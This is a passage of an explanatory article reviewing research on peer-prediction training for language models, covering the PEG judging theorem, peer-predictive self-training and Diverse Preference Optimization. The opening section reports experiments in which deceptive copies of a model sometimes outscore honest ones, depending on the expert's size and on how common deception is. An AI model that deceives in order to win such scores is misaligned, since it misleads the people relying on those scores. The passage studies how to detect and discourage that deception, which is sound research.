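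Some of their other results don't fit this pattern. When they compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from a seven-billion-parameter expert scoring participants about a fifth of its size. In a separate test, the correlation between an expert's scores and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters but −0.16 for one with seven billion. A developer would therefore have to test an expert on questions with known answers before trusting it.

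The scores also depend on how common deception is. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four copies of Llama, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. In another test, where the participants came from different model families, small experts still did well, so the score measures more than similarity to the majority.

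The score could still favour common ways of reasoning. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the text. An unusual but valid argument may do little to help the expert predict a conventional one. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure diversity, and their training experiment couldn't have shown whether different models converge, because the participants were all copies of a single model.

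### A theorem about honest judges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several models judge whether another model's answers were correct. Their method, Peer Elicitation Games (PEG), splits a batch of questions into two parts and counts, for each part, how often two judges gave each combination of verdicts. The determinant of the counts is

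(both "yes") × (both "no") − (first "yes", second "no") × (first "no", second "yes").

Suppose that in one part the judges agree on "yes" twice and on "no" twice, and in the other they agree on "yes" twice, agree on "no" once and disagree once. The determinants are 4 and 2, and the payment is their product, 8. A judge that always says "yes" makes both determinants zero.

Their theorem states that, with at least two judges and at least four questions, honest reporting maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the others do. To see why, suppose a judge changes a fraction a of its "yes" verdicts to "no" and a fraction b of its "no" verdicts to "yes". This multiplies the expected determinant by 1 − a − b and the expected payment by (1 − a − b)². The payment factor is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only if the judge always reports honestly or always reports the opposite.

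"Honest" here means reporting what the judge believes, and that belief can be wrong. To connect beliefs with the truth, Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' mistakes are independent given the right answer. They justify this by saying that the judges run separately, but that only makes the models' random sampling independent. If two models learned the same misconception from the same web text, they will make the same mistake in separate runs. In this experiment, two of the three judges were DeepSeek models, one of them built on a Qwen model, and the third was the Qwen model that had written the answers.

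Shared errors also increase the payment. In the example with two judges that are each right 80% of the time, the expected determinant is 0.09 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, close to what researchers have measured between different models, the expected payment is about 3.6 times as high as with independent errors. If the judges make exactly the same errors, it is 7.7 times as high.

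The theorem still holds, because a judge with fixed beliefs does best by reporting them. But training can change a model's beliefs and teach it to use any feature of a question that helps predict its peers' answers, including one that misleads them all. Rewarding mutual information or the determinant removes the incentive to agree by always saying "yes", but it still favours models that are right and wrong on the same questions. Reducing a belief to a yes-or-no verdict also causes problems. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, shows that most equilibria of several well-known yes-or-no rules disappear when participants know more than they can report.

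PEG raised the accuracy of the judges' majority vote on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 70.7% to 87.0%. A method that rewards agreement between a judge and the model that wrote the answers reached 77.5%. PEG adjusts only the probabilities of each model's verdicts on the questions at hand and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The judges also seem to have become more alike. Their accuracies were 83%, 57% and 60% before PEG, and 85%, 86% and 86% after it. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 74% of the time before PEG and 94% after. The actual vote fell short of those figures by about 4 points before and 7 after. This only hints at convergence, since the remaining mistakes may be on the hardest questions.

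### Different models trained with a prediction score

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of three different models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). The models answer a question in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer is treated as the group's answer. Each model before the last then trains on its own answer, but it trains less on that answer the more the answer helps it predict the group's.

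As Feng and colleagues write the formula, training raises the probability of the model's own answer, and raises it most when that answer is least like the group's. This should preserve disagreement, although they describe the method as correcting answers that don't fit the group's.

Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and every model did better than it did after fine-tuning on majority-vote labels. The majority vote's lead over the average model grew on two of the three sets (from 8.4 to 11.0 points on one of them) and fell on the third. This lead shrank after Yuan and colleagues trained their models on a joint vote. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with these models keeping more of their differences than Yuan's did.

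Jiang and colleagues warn that developers who train on text from several models may overestimate its diversity, because different models already give similar answers to open-ended requests.

### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how answer pairs are chosen for direct preference optimization (DPO). DivPO samples many answers to a prompt and scores their quality with a reward model. It then trains the model to prefer the rarest of the good answers over the most common of the poor ones.

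Suppose five of ten stories about a lost key are good. In four of those, the key opens a dead grandfather's desk, and in the fifth it opens a locker at an abandoned swimming pool. A majority vote would favour the desk stories, but DivPO trains the model towards the locker story.

A threshold sets which answers count as good or poor. At 10%, answers in the top tenth of the score range are good and those in the bottom tenth are poor. At 0%, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

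Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, more than a tenth of the people had the name Astrid. On average, the number of different values for each attribute was 24% of the number of valid answers. Ordinary DPO on newly sampled answers cut this to 8.5%, while DivPO raised it to 54.1%, with slightly higher quality. (The paper reports this as a 45.6% improvement over DPO, but that is the difference in percentage points. The figure was more than six times as high.)

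For stories, they trained models to suggest five keywords for a title, then had the original Llama write a paragraph from each set of keywords. The table shows the number of different words in sixteen stories and the reward model's average quality score.

| | Different words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
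| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

Compared with DPO, the 30% threshold produced 15% more distinct words and a 2% lower quality score, and the 50% threshold produced 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower score. These counts don't show how much the plots varied, because stories can tell the same plot in different words, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

DivPO also needs a measure of quality that is separate from popularity. If a developer used the majority vote to judge answers to a mathematics problem with no answer key, DivPO would still train the model to give the majority's answer and could vary only the reasoning behind it.

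Variety within each model also doesn't guarantee variety between models. DivPO treats an answer as rare if one model seldom gives it, but another model may have the same rare answers, as Parikh found with unusual fruits. A developer could instead measure rarity across several models' answers, but Lanchantin and colleagues trained only one model at a time.

### What researchers have tested

None of these studies measured between-model diversity before and after training. DivPO has the best evidence on diversity, but only within one model. Liu and colleagues measured entropy within each model, while Qiu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues mainly measured accuracy or honesty. PEG's accuracy figures give an indirect hint of convergence, but PEG did not change the models' weights.

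Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues could fill this gap most easily, because they already have different models trained on the same problems.
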